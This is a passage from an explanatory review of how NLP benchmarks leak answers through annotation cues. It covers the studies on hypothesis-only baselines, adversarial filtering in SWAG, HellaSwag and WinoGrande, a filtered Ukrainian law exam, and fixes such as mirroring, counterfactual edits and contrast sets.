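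Requiring explanations did little good. About half of the explanations the researchers checked were duplicates or near-duplicates, such as "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question". No group's data was clearly better for training models, though with about 1,500 items per group, a modest benefit would have been hard to detect. After the workers were trained, a question from the expert group cost $1.75, the same as a baseline question, but the discarded practice work raised its overall cost to $3.76.

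The linguists measured particular cues and told workers to avoid them, and label leakage grew more slowly. On a different task, the experts asked for better questions in general, and the questions improved but the cue remained. Writing well and hiding the label seem to be separate goals, and workers need to be told about the need to hide the label explicitly.

### Writing against a model

For Adversarial NLI, published in 2020, crowdworkers tried to write hypotheses that a trained model would label wrongly. This gave them a reason to avoid familiar cues, even without a list of them. If a model has learned that "never" suggests contradiction, a contradiction containing "never" is unlikely to fool it. The process ran in rounds, each with a model that was harder to fool.

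Classifiers trained on small datasets find almost no cues in the hypotheses. Vania and colleagues trained six of them, on their own five datasets and a MultiNLI sample, and all scored about 33% on Adversarial NLI. Bowman and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier scored 34.3% after training on 8,500 items drawn from a combination of SNLI, MultiNLI and Adversarial NLI. But only about one in seven items in that combination is adversarial, and a model trained on the same sample with both sentences scored just 35.7%. Since that model had hardly learned the task, the low hypothesis-only score is weak evidence that the hypotheses lack cues.

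Bowman and colleagues also trained on all 1.1 million items in the combination:

| Test data | Training data | Hypotheses alone | Both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial NLI | All three datasets | 53.2% | 61.5% |
| MultiNLI | MultiNLI | 62.0% | 90.4% |

With enough training data, the classifier reached 53.2% accuracy on Adversarial NLI without seeing a premise, about 20 points above chance. That is about 70% of the model's margin over chance when it saw both sentences, compared with about half on MultiNLI. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Adversarial NLI, because its workers were trying to fool RoBERTa, the kind of model Bowman and colleagues used, which lowers the model's score on complete items. But 53.2% without a premise is a problem regardless of the comparison. Writing against a model discourages the cues that model already uses, but workers can still develop new habits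 that a later model can learn.

Adversarial items did not clearly make better training data either. With RoBERTa, training on the full combination gave slightly higher scores on the eight other tasks than training on MultiNLI alone (70.4 against 70.0). With 8,500 items from each, MultiNLI gave the higher scores (71.0 against 70.5). Since most of the combination comes from SNLI and MultiNLI, neither result isolates the effect of the adversarial items.

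### Language models as writers

By 2022, language models wrote well enough to do part of the work. GPT-3 helped to generate new items for the NLI dataset *WANLI* (2022), and crowdworkers revised and labelled them. The paper argues that people's judgement is better spent on revising and evaluating text than on writing it from scratch. This resembles the editing procedure that worked well against cues for Bowman and colleagues, but their annotators started from the premise, which has no label. A draft that a model writes to fit a label can already contain a cue, and a worker who checks drafts one at a time is unlikely to notice it.

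How strong such cues can be is clear from an experiment by Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*. They gave three language models essentially the same instructions as SNLI's crowdworkers and had each write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training captions. They then trained BERT on each writer's hypotheses, without the premises, and tested it on other hypotheses by the same writer:

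| Writer | BERT's accuracy from hypotheses alone | A common sign of contradiction | Times it occurs | Share in contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's crowdworkers | 72% | sleeping | 1,747 | 84% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | bench | 8,545 | 87% |
| Llama 2 70B | 91% | celebrity | 2,359 | 92% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | swimming | 16,281 | 92% |

Each writer's training set has about 44,500 contradictions, and more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contain the phrase "swimming in a pool", which works well for contradicting a caption about hikers, for example. In SNLI, many weak cues together reveal the label, but in the model-written sets a handful of words is enough. A simple classifier limited to ten words labeled more than 60% of each model's hypotheses correctly, while on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

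Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 items from each source by hand and agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels and 93% of SNLI's, so label quality was not the problem. The models had not simply copied SNLI either, since their hypotheses shared few words with the originals.

This experiment may also help explain why people leave cues. The models reproduced words from the prompt, as SNLI's workers may have done with their instructions. "Someone" and "catch" appear in the prompt's example of a neutral hypothesis, and Llama used "Someone" 4,092 times, almost always in neutral hypotheses. "Sitting" and "couch", also from the prompt, became signs of contradiction in Mistral's hypotheses. Relying on a single model is also an extreme case of relying on one prolific writer, because there are no other writers whose different habits might dilute its own.

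These models date from 2023. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that newer ones can avoid the best-known cues when told to, but the classifier in their test could detect only MultiNLI's cues. A model that replaced "not" with a new cue, such as mentioning swimming pools, would pass the same test. A fair check therefore requires a classifier trained on the model's own hypotheses.

Crowdworkers may also use a language model to do the task. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk summarise texts and looked for signs of machine writing in their keystrokes and summaries. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Summarising is especially easy to delegate, and they caution that the share may differ elsewhere. SNLI, MultiNLI and the Story Cloze Test are too old to be affected,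 but newer datasets credited to crowdworkers may contain the writing habits of both people and language models.

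## Does removing the easy items clean a benchmark?

In adversarial filtering, designers use a model to detect cues in the finished items and remove whatever the model handles too easily, rather than changing how people write answers. They can replace wrong answers that are easy to rule out with harder ones, which requires a ready supply of new wrong answers, or delete whole items, which requires a dataset large enough to lose some.

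### Replacing the wrong answers

*SWAG* (2018) introduced the method with 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. The context is a caption, and the right ending is the caption that actually followed it. SWAG's designers wanted to avoid the cues that people leave when they invent wrong endings, so they had a small language model write those. The procedure, as Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, describe it, goes as follows:

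1. The language model writes far more wrong endings than the test needs.
2. The designers split the questions at random into a training part and a test part.
3. They train several classifiers on the training part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
4. In the test part, they replace the wrong endings that the classifiers spot easily with others from the supply.
5. They repeat this with new splits until the classifiers' accuracy stops falling.

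People then weeded out any machine-written endings that seemed realistic.

When SWAG appeared, people scored 88% and the best model 59%, with a chance level of 25%. BERT soon reached 86.7%. To find out how, Zellers and colleagues trained and tested it on altered versions of the questions:

| What BERT received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Context and endings | 86.7% |
| Endings alone | 74.8% |
| Endings alone, with their words in random order | 60.4% |

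Even with no context and scrambled endings, BERT did slightly better than the previous best model did on complete questions. The filter had removed the cues that its own simple classifiers could use, but BERT could use others.

A stronger classifier in the filter would not have been enough. Zellers and colleagues repeated the filtering with BERT-Large as the classifier. The classifier's accuracy fell below 30% on endings from OpenAI's first GPT model, but on endings from SWAG's original language model it never fell below about 75%, however many endings they replaced. A filter can only choose among the endings it is given, so it cannot remove a flaw that nearly all of them share.

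HellaSwag therefore used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT-Large to filter them. Its 70,000 questions are based on video captions and how-to articles from WikiHow. People scored 95.6%. BERT-Large scored 47.3%, the best result of any model tested, even though the designers had filtered the endings against it. Zellers and colleagues did not expect the test to stay hard, and argued that benchmarks must keep evolving with the models.

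By 2025, models did well on HellaSwag but needed the context much less than its designers had intended. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba, chose the right ending for 92% of the questions with the context and about 70% without it. They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check all 10,042 validation questions. It judged the right ending nonsensical in 1.5% of them, and at least one of the three wrong endings nonsensical in 84.5%, which is about 46% per wrong ending if faults occur independently. Claude knew which ending was supposed to be right, which may have influenced its judgement, but the difference is very large. GPT had generated the wrong endings, so they had its writing habits instead of those of crowdworkers.

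### Deleting whole items

AFLite ("lightweight adversarial filtering") doesn't need a supply of new answers. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) developed it for *WinoGrande*, a crowdsourced test modelled on the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older test written by experts. In a typical item from the older test, "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", the test-taker must say what "it" refers to. A twin sentence replaces "large" with "small", which changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. For WinoGrande, crowdworkers wrote such pairs for 40 cents each, with a blank in place of the pronoun.

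Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, then applied AFLite to SNLI and other datasets. It works like this:

1. Fine-tune a language model, such as RoBERTa, on a small share of the items, and set those items aside.
2. Use this model to turn each remaining item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The embeddings stay fixed from here on.
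3. Choose a random training portion, train a simple linear classifier on its embeddings, and let it predict the labels of all the other items. Do this for 64 different random splits.
4. Give each item a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were correct.
5. Delete the items with the highest scores, up to a set number per round and only if they score at least 0.75.
6. Return to step 3 with the items that are left. Stop when a round finds too few predictable items or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

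For SNLI, AFLite trained each classifier on 50,000 items, so in the first round an item was left out of training in about 58 of the 64 splits. If 50 of those 58 classifiers predicted its label correctly, its score would be 0.86, and AFLite could delete it. AFLite could delete up to 10,000 items in each round.

The language model processes the data only once, so the method takes little compute. Repeating the filtering makes the remaining items harder, though. When Le Bras and colleagues deleted the same number of SNLI items in one pass, using a single model's predictions, RoBERTa scored 72.1% on the remaining items, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure.

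An embedding represents the whole item, including the premise or question, so AFLite can detect cues that an answer-only test misses, such as overlap in wording between two sentences. But it cannot distinguish a cue from reasoning that is easy for the language model.

In WinoGrande, for example, AFLite kept 12,282 of about 47,000 questions. It deleted one in which a monkey loves playing with balls and ignores blocks "because he found them exciting". Sakaguchi and colleagues consider this a dataset bias, because a program can answer by matching the pleasant word "exciting" to the thing the monkey loved. But knowing that animals play with things that excite them is also common sense, which the test was meant to measure. In a question that AFLite kept, Robert woke up at nine and Samuel at six, "so he had less time to get ready for school". Answering it requires comparing the two times, and matching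 pleasant words to pleasant things doesn't help.

### What happened to SNLI

In their strictest test on SNLI, Le Bras and colleagues kept 92,000 of 550,000 training items and filtered the evaluation items in the same way. They also trained models on a random sample of the same size, to separate the effect of filtering from that of having less data:

| | All of SNLI | Random sample | After AFLite |
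|---|---|---|---|
| Training items | 550,000 | 92,000 | 92,000 |
| RoBERTa, both sentences | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypotheses alone | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

AFLite made the hypotheses less informative. The hypothesis-only score of 48.5% is still well above one third, but always answering "neutral" would also beat one third, because the filtered data has many more neutral items than contradictions. On MultiNLI, the hypothesis-only score fell from 60.3% to 44.4%, and the score with both sentences fell from 90.3% to 66.2%.

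A filter that keeps the items a model tends to get wrong will lower that model's score even if the dataset contains no cues, so Le Bras and colleagues go too far when they present the lower scores as more accurate estimates of what models can do. Suppose a careful reader makes mistakes on 7% of the items in a perfect test. If someone deletes most of the items that such readers get right, they will look incompetent on the remaining test. We would expect a large drop if the original score depended on cues, but also if the filter selected for difficulty.

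The filter also keeps items with doubtful labels, since these are hard to predict. This may be why people's scores fell by ten points. For example, one retained item pairs the premise "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" with the hypothesis "A man giving a speech" and is labeled neutral, though many readers would call it an entailment.

Results on other tests are better evidence, because their items weren't selected with AFLite. For these tests, Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI more mildly, keeping 182,000 items. They trained RoBERTa separately on all of SNLI, on a random sample of 182,000 items and on the filtered data, then tested it on datasets it had not trained on. The first three rows below show results on parts of HANS, which was built to mislead models that rely on word overlap. Every hypothesis in these parts reuses the premise's words but doesn't follow from it. For example,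 "The judge saw the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer saw the judge".

| Test | All of SNLI | Random sample | After AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, same words in any order | 88.4% | 56.6% | 94.1% |
| HANS, an unbroken stretch of the premise | 28.2% | 19.6% | 46.3% |
| HANS, a complete phrase from the premise | 21.7% | 13.8% | 38.5% |
| Items that need world knowledge | 51.8% | 56.4% | 53.9% |
| Stress test of reasoning about meaning | 77.9% | 68.4% | 79.1% |
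| Stress test with typos | 79.8% | 78.6% | 79.5% |

Training on the third of the data that AFLite selected worked about as well as training on all of it, and much better on HANS. This pattern makes sense because the SNLI items that AFLite deleted tended to share more words between premise and hypothesis, so the remaining items gave a model less basis for treating shared words as a sign of entailment. The improvement on complete phrases is uncertain, since results varied widely between the five training runs. On the other kinds of item, filtering changed accuracy by less than three points in either direction.

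After further training on Adversarial NLI, the model first trained on the filtered data scored higher in all three of that dataset's rounds, by 6.6, 0.8 and 2.7 points. These figures come from single runs, so the two smaller differences may be due to chance.

### What a filter deletes and what it adds

Some of the items AFLite deleted from SNLI were good tests of an easy inference. In one, the premise is "A man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand" and the hypothesis is "A man smiles". Similarly, the word "animal" is a sign of entailment in SNLI, but inferring "animal" from "dog" is also correct, and a benchmark that loses most such items no longer tests whether a model can make that inference. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that their method may delete genuinely easy examples.

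AFLite removed at least one faulty item along with the sound ones. The item had the premise "The dog is catching a treat", the hypothesis "The cat is not catching a treat" and the label contradiction. The label is wrong because both sentences can be true. The word "not" made the item predictable, so the filter removed it.

Deletion can also create new cues. In Gururangan and colleagues' example, removing every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a sign that the label is not contradiction. AFLite partly guards against this because new classifiers learn the reversed cue in the next round, and the filter starts deleting items with the other labels that contain "no". It stops when the word appears about equally often with every label, since the classifiers then no longer agree on a prediction. This works only for cues that the embeddings represent and that a linear classifier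 can use.

In WinoGrande, deletion undid some of the protection provided by the workers' instructions. When both twins are present, the words they share can't reveal the answer, because each word occurs once with each answer. AFLite often deleted only one twin. Sakaguchi and colleagues say that about a third of the remaining questions lack their twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) puts the share at slightly more than half.

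WinoGrande did not stay difficult for long either. At its release, the best model scored 79.1%, compared with 94% for people. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* reports that a system called UNICORN had reached 91.2% by early 2022, "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4 given only a few examples. High scores alone don't show whether these systems found new cues or became better at the task.

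### Is the filter fair to the model that did the filtering?

A filter that keeps the items one model gets wrong puts that model at a disadvantage, along with models that make similar mistakes. A comparison between models could then depend on which one the designers used for filtering. Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with three different models, which makes it possible to check this. One was ESIM, an older network that also appears in the comparison of Easy and Hard items. The ESIM used for filtering had simple word embeddings, while the version tested here, ESIM+ELMo, has better ones.

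| Model used for filtering | ESIM+ELMo | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa's lead over BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 91.3% | 92.6% | 1.3 points |
| ESIM | 61.5% | 74.7% | 78.9% | 4.2 points |
| BERT | 54.2% | 61.8% | 71.4% | 9.6 points |
| RoBERTa | 51.9% | 57.0% | 62.6% | 5.6 points |

RoBERTa leads BERT by 9.6 points on the test filtered with BERT, but by only 5.6 on the test filtered with RoBERTa, although the second test is harder for both. The order of the three models never changes, and BERT-Large likewise came first on the test built from its own mistakes. When models are this far apart, the unfairness distorts the gaps between them more than their ranking, but two models of nearly equal ability could easily switch ranks.

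The table also shows that filtering with a weak model has less effect on a strong one. Filtering with ESIM lowered ESIM+ELMo's score by 27 points but RoBERTa's by only 14.

### GoldenSwag

Chizhov and colleagues tried to repair HellaSwag by selecting a subset called GoldenSwag. They deleted questions with nonsense or grammatical errors in the context or right ending, grammatical errors in a wrong ending, more than one good ending, or endings of very different lengths. They also deleted every question that at least seven of ten models had answered correctly without the context. This left 1,525 of the 10,042 questions.

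The models then did much worse without the context, and the smaller ones fell below chance. But these same models' answers had helped determine which questions to delete, so the result is weak evidence of how any other model would perform.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) ran a stricter test in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the right ending from the four endings alone. It was correct on 87% of HellaSwag and 93% of GoldenSwag. The cleaning had made the endings less revealing to models that were only prompted, but not to a model trained to tell right endings from wrong ones.

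Why the score rose is unclear, but the deletion rules may have raised it in two ways. First, they changed the mix of sources. Claude had found ungrammatical contexts in 95.7% of the video-caption questions, so at most about 140 of those can have survived. At least 91% of GoldenSwag must therefore come from WikiHow, compared with 68% of HellaSwag. WikiHow endings are about three times as long as the others, and Zellers and colleagues had found in their filtering experiments that longer machine-written endings were easier to recognise.

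The other possible reason is the rule about length. Chizhov and colleagues deleted all questions in which the longest and shortest endings differed by more than 30%. When the difference was between 15% and 30%, they deleted only the questions in which the longest ending was right. Like deleting every contradiction that contains "no", this creates a new clue. The longest ending is always wrong in the remaining questions with a 15% to 30% difference, so a program that learns this can rule out one of the four options.

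GoldenSwag's other faults are not unusual for repaired benchmarks. Balepur and colleagues report in *BenchMarker* that earlier repairs fixed the problems they targeted but often introduced new ones, such as implausible distractors or several correct answers.

### A filtered law exam

HellaSwag's wrong endings came from a language model, and most of the other filtered datasets came from crowdworkers. Ovcharov instead studied 11,990 questions that examiners wrote for candidate judges in Ukraine. He filtered them with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and then tested models he had not used for filtering.

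Haiku answered each item eight times from the four options alone, without the question, with the options in random order each time. A guesser would be right twice on average and would have a 2.7% chance of being right at least five times. Ovcharov rejected every item that Haiku got right five times or more. The leak was concentrated in a minority of items. Haiku was right all eight times on 1,419 items, whereas guessing would produce about 0.2 such items on average.

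The filter kept 8,128 items. On these, Haiku's accuracy without the question was 0.204, below the chance level of 0.25. The score is below chance because the filter kept nearly all of the 3,517 items on which Haiku had never chosen the right answer, usually because it favored one of the distractors. In principle, someone could exploit this by ruling out Haiku's choice and guessing among the other three options, but they would be right only 26.5% of the time.

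Other models still found the right answer in the filtered items. The third column gives the score that a model's preference for certain positions would earn by itself, calculated as in the example of Llama 3.1 8B above:

| Model | Accuracy without the question, kept items | Expected from position habit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.515 | 0.250 | +0.265 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.493 | 0.253 | +0.240 |
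| GPT-5.4 | 0.349 | 0.244 | +0.105 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.320 | 0.238 | +0.081 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.274 | 0.243 | +0.031 |
| Nova Pro | 0.232 | 0.246 | −0.014 |
| Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 0.204 | 0.247 | −0.043 |

Of 18 models not used in the filtering, four still scored well above what their preference for certain answer positions would produce, and the other 14 scored at most 0.031 above it. The filtered exam is therefore clean for most models, but GPT-5.6 can still answer about half of it without seeing the question.

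The filter did find items that leak their answers to models in general. On a sample of 200 rejected items, 11 of the 12 models tested scored between 0.518 and 0.789 without the question. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which nearly always answers A.

Models that tended to choose the same options as Haiku also lost more from the filtering, which supports the worry about fairness. The correlation is 0.89 across 12 models but falls to 0.58 without Llama 3.1 8B. With the question visible, however, the filter does not seem to have penalized Haiku in particular. Haiku scored 23 points lower on kept items than on rejected ones, but three models not involved in the filtering dropped by even more.

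#### Had the models memorised the exam?

The exam and its answer key have been public since July 2024, so newer models may have seen them during training. One of Ovcharov's two checks for this was to test GPT-4o, whose training data reportedly ends in October 2023. He found an advantage of only 0.012 over its position habit. This is consistent with the newer models having memorised the answers, but GPT-4o is also weaker than they are, so the comparison can't settle whether they did.

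The more informative check was whether a model could reproduce a hidden distractor. Examiners invent the wording of distractors, so a model can't work it out from knowledge of the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the hidden option almost word for word in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so both had probably seen some of the exam. Without the question, though, neither model did better on the items it could reproduce than on the others. The margins of error are wide, around 20 points either way, and GPT-5.6 was not part of this check. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, but it could explain some of it.

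#### What gave the answers away

Length and position explain very little here. The right option is on average only 2.6 characters longer than a distractor, and the best of Ovcharov's simple rules beat guessing by only about five points. Examiners also didn't reveal the right answers by copying them from statutes. A program that searched 280,059 current editions of Ukrainian legislation for the options' opening words found the right answer in 12.8% of cases, mostly because it seldom found exactly one of the four options.

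Ovcharov concludes that the models recognise plausible law. For example, one question asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one distractor is "perform various everyday transactions". The two options have nearly the same length and structure, and the Ukrainian words for "minor" and "various" look much alike. But only the first option is a phrase from the Civil Code, so a model trained on the code can choose it without seeing the question, by using knowledge of the subject rather than the examiners' writing habits. Tests based on simple rules can't rule out subtler habits, and a classifier trained on the options would be a better test for those.

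LEXam, a set of Swiss university law exams, supports this explanation. Every option in its 1,655 four-choice items refers to numbered statements in the question, as in "i and iii". Without the question, the options contain no legal content to judge, and GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 0.228, slightly below chance.

This may be why filtering failed against stronger models. A modest classifier can find a writing habit such as overusing "never", and deleting items can bring it into balance. Plausible legal content has no such pattern, and a model with more legal knowledge will recognise it in items where Haiku could not. Replacing the distractors instead of deleting items did not produce a neutral test either, as the next section explains.

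Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting a smaller benchmark. Deleting every item that GPT-5.6 answered correctly without the question would leave only about 3,900 of the original 11,990, and many of the deleted items would be ones it got right by chance.

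## Does rewriting or balancing the answers remove the cues?

Designers can change the text of items instead of deleting them, so that each cue is equally common under every label. A program could still detect the cue, but following it would not improve its score. The strictest method is mirroring, in which the designer leaves both answers to an item unchanged and writes a second question for which the wrong answer becomes the right one.

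### A mirrored pair

Balanced COPA, which *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* introduced, applies this to the test of causes and effects described above. Five fluent English speakers wrote a new premise for each of the 500 training questions. In this pair, the task is to choose the more plausible cause:

| | Original premise: "The woman hummed to herself." | New premise: "The woman trembled." |
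|---|---|---|
| She was in a good mood. | right | wrong |
| She was nervous. | wrong | right |

The word "a" is a cue in COPA. In 106 of the original training questions, it appears in only one of the two alternatives, and that alternative is right in 61 of them (57.5%). Mirroring gives each of these questions a twin with the same alternatives and the opposite answer. Choosing the alternative with "a" is then right in 61 originals and 45 twins, exactly half of the 212 questions.

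The same reasoning applies to every cue in the alternatives, including those nobody has noticed. A program without the premise receives the same input for both twins, so it chooses the same alternative both times and scores 50%, however powerful it is. Filtering offers no such guarantee, as GPT-5.6's results on the Ukrainian law exam showed.

Mirrored questions can be slightly harder to read. Crowdworkers' majority answers were right for all 100 questions sampled from the original set and for 97 of 100 sampled from the balanced set. In one tricky item, the original premise is "I received a package in the mail" and the more plausible result is "The package triggered my curiosity". In the mirrored version, the narrator receives "someone's package", and the more plausible result is taking it to the post office.

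The project left COPA's test questions unchanged, so the guarantee covers only the training data. It could still measure whether models relied less on cues after training on balanced data. In the table below, the Easy test questions are the 190 that RoBERTa had answered correctly without the premise in each of three runs, and the other 310 are Hard.

| Model | Training questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
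| BERT | 500 original | 83.9% | 71.9% |
| BERT | 500 balanced | 76.8% | 72.8% |
| BERT | 1,000 balanced | 74.7% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa | 500 original | 91.6% | 85.3% |
| RoBERTa | 500 balanced | 87.4% | 85.4% |
| RoBERTa | 1,000 balanced | 88.9% | 89.0% |

Training on the full balanced set closed the gap between Easy and Hard questions for both models. With equal amounts of training data, the gap narrowed almost entirely because Easy scores fell. Hard scores rose by less than a point, well within the variation between runs. Balancing removed a shortcut, but most of the improvement on Hard questions probably came from having twice as many examples.

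### Mirroring the test itself

Niven and Kao also mirrored the test questions of their argument dataset, in which crowdworkers had written the right and wrong warrants. The workers had written each wrong warrant to support the opposite of the claim, so negating the claim made the wrong warrant right. For example, when "Google is not a harmful monopoly" becomes "Google is a harmful monopoly", the right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Across the original and mirrored questions together, the word "not", the strongest cue in the warrants, appears equally often in right and wrong answers.

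| What BERT received | Original test, best run | Mirrored test, best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, reason and warrants | 77.0% | 53.3% |
| Warrants alone | 71.2% | 50.2% |

The result shows that BERT's high score depended on cues. It is weaker evidence for Niven and Kao's conclusion that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension, because BERT had trained only on the original items, where cues were available. BERT also had to notice a negated claim, and *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* suggests that its insensitivity to negation may explain part of the failure. A model that understood everything except the "not" in a claim would score 50% on this test.

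When Niven and Kao included mirrored items in the training data, BERT beat chance. They attribute this to patterns that link claims to warrants, which mirroring doesn't remove because it balances only the warrants. In any mirrored dataset, a program can also exploit a cue if it can tell the mirrored questions from the originals by their style. It can then follow the cue in the originals and do the opposite in the mirrored questions.

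### Balancing both sentences

In FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, a model must decide whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it, or is insufficient. Annotators made false claims by altering existing ones, often by negating them. In the training data, 83% of uses of "did not" are in refuted claims. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019), BERT trained on the claims alone scored 61.7%, compared with 33.3% by chance. With only the labels "supports" and "refutes", RoBERTa scored 79.1% without the evidence and 92.2% with it, according to *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020).

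To balance the claims and the evidence together, Schuster and colleagues took 239 pairs with these two labels and wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence for each. Every claim goes with both pieces of evidence, which gives 956 pairs:

| | He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons. | He played for the Giants and no other team. |
|---|---|---|
| Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers. | refutes | supports |
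| Magic Johnson played for the Lakers. | supports | refutes |

Each row and each column contains both labels once, so a program given only the claim or only the evidence will score 50%. But a combination of cues can still reveal the label, as in the coded dataset that Feng and colleagues built. In this example, a program could get all four answers right, without using any information about basketball, by answering "supports" when both sentences contain a negation or neither does, and "refutes" otherwise.

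Models trained on FEVER did much worse on the newly written pairs than on the ordinary ones. BERT fell from 86.2% to 58.3%, and the leading system from a FEVER competition fell from 81.8% to 58.7%. These scores leave out the original pairs, so the cues no longer cancel exactly. A program that correctly judged an original claim from its wording alone would be wrong when the same claim appeared with the opposite evidence, so it could score below 50%. Both models scored above 50%, so they were probably using the evidence some of the time.

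### Editing instead of writing

The designers of the Story Cloze Test tried to remove the cues by changing how crowdworkers wrote the endings. Sharma and colleagues collected 5,000 new stories and compared two procedures. In the first, workers wrote a right and a wrong ending as before, but had to stay on the story's subject, keep the two endings within two words of each other in length, and match their tone where possible. In the second, workers edited the story's last sentence until the story no longer made sense. The edited sentence had to make sense by itself and stay within three words of the original length, and workers could not simply insert "not".

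A classifier that saw only the endings scored 70.9% on the first set and 69.5% on the second, so the two procedures worked about equally well. Sharma and colleagues chose the editing procedure. After workers checked the stories, the rebuilt test and validation sets each had 1,571 items.

| Method | Original test | Rebuilt test |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that sees only the endings | 71.5% | 64.4% |
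| Best system of early 2018, which also uses the story | 77.6% | 60.8% |
| Choosing the ending whose words are closer in meaning to the story's | 53.9% | 59.4% |
| People | 100% | 100% |

Rebuilding the endings removed about a third of the ending-only classifier's lead over chance. The best system now did worse than a classifier given only the endings, which suggests that the system had relied heavily on cues in the old endings. The simple rule based on word meanings improved, perhaps because workers often spoiled an ending by swapping in a word that didn't belong in the story.

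Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that hidden patterns remain in the new endings. One likely cause is that workers edited only the wrong ending of each pair, so any trace of editing suggests that the ending is wrong. Mirroring avoids this because each answer appears once as right and once as wrong.

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had crowdworkers edit texts so that a different label became correct, without making unnecessary changes. They used film reviews and a sample of 2,500 SNLI items. For SNLI, some workers changed the hypothesis and others changed the premise. One premise describes an older man with glasses, and the original hypothesis, "The man has no glasses", contradicts it. A worker changed the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses" to make the label entailment, and to "The man wears bifocals"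 to make it neutral.

The next table gives the accuracy of two versions of a neural network that saw only the hypotheses. Both trained on 8,300 items, but the second version's items included edited ones as well as originals.

| Test items | Most common label | Trained on originals | Trained on originals and edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SNLI | 34.7% | 60.2% | 44.0% |
| Edited hypotheses | 34.6% | 46.6% | 43.2% |
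| Edited premises | 34.6% | 20.5% | 25.8% |
| All edited items | 34.6% | 33.6% | 34.5% |

Training with edited items weakened the network's use of cues on the original items, but the network still scored nine points higher than always guessing the most common label. Its near-chance score on all edited items together averages one score above chance and one below. When workers edited a premise, they kept the hypothesis but made its old label wrong, so a network that still predicts the old label from the hypothesis will score below chance.

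Workers also showed habits when making the edits. "No" was among the ten words they most often inserted when turning an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction, and it was also common in SNLI's original contradictions. BERT could tell edited film reviews from originals 77.3% of the time, where chance is 50%. When it tried to do the same with the SNLI edits, it was at most three points better than always giving the most common answer.

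### Does training on edited data help?

In the original film reviews, the word "horror" predicted a negative opinion. Workers who turned negative reviews into positive ones had no reason to remove the word, since it names a genre. When the original and edited reviews were combined, "horror" appeared with both labels and no longer predicted either.

Kaushik and colleagues tested whether this carried over to other sources. They trained BERT on 3,400 film reviews, either all original or half edited, and then tested it on other kinds of text:

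| Test | Originals only | Originals and edits |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter posts | 79.3% | 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3% | 89.4% |

For inference data, the gains were mostly limited to the edited items. BERT trained on 8,300 original SNLI items scored 77.8% on original test items and 44.6% on those with edited premises. When trained on a set of the same size that included edited items, it scored 73.5% and 64.6%. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) looked for wider benefits but did not find them, in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization than Unaugmented Data*. Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute such mixed results to a lack of variety in the edits. A model learns to use the features that workers changed, but may neglect equally useful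 ones they left unchanged.

### Contrast sets

Researchers can also keep edited items out of training and use them only to test whether a model relies on cues. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) recommends that a benchmark's authors edit some of its test items in small ways that usually change the correct label. The edited versions of one original item form a contrast set.

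In an item from MC-TACO, a test of reasoning about time, Tom is "now a dissolute alcoholic", and the model must judge whether "Every other night" is a likely answer to how often he drinks. In the edited version, Tom "keeps very healthy habits", and the same answer becomes unlikely. A program that looks only at the answer's wording will judge both versions the same way, so it will get one right and the other wrong. The researchers therefore also measure consistency, which gives credit only if the model gets every item in a set right. On this pair, such a program would score zero, while random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time.

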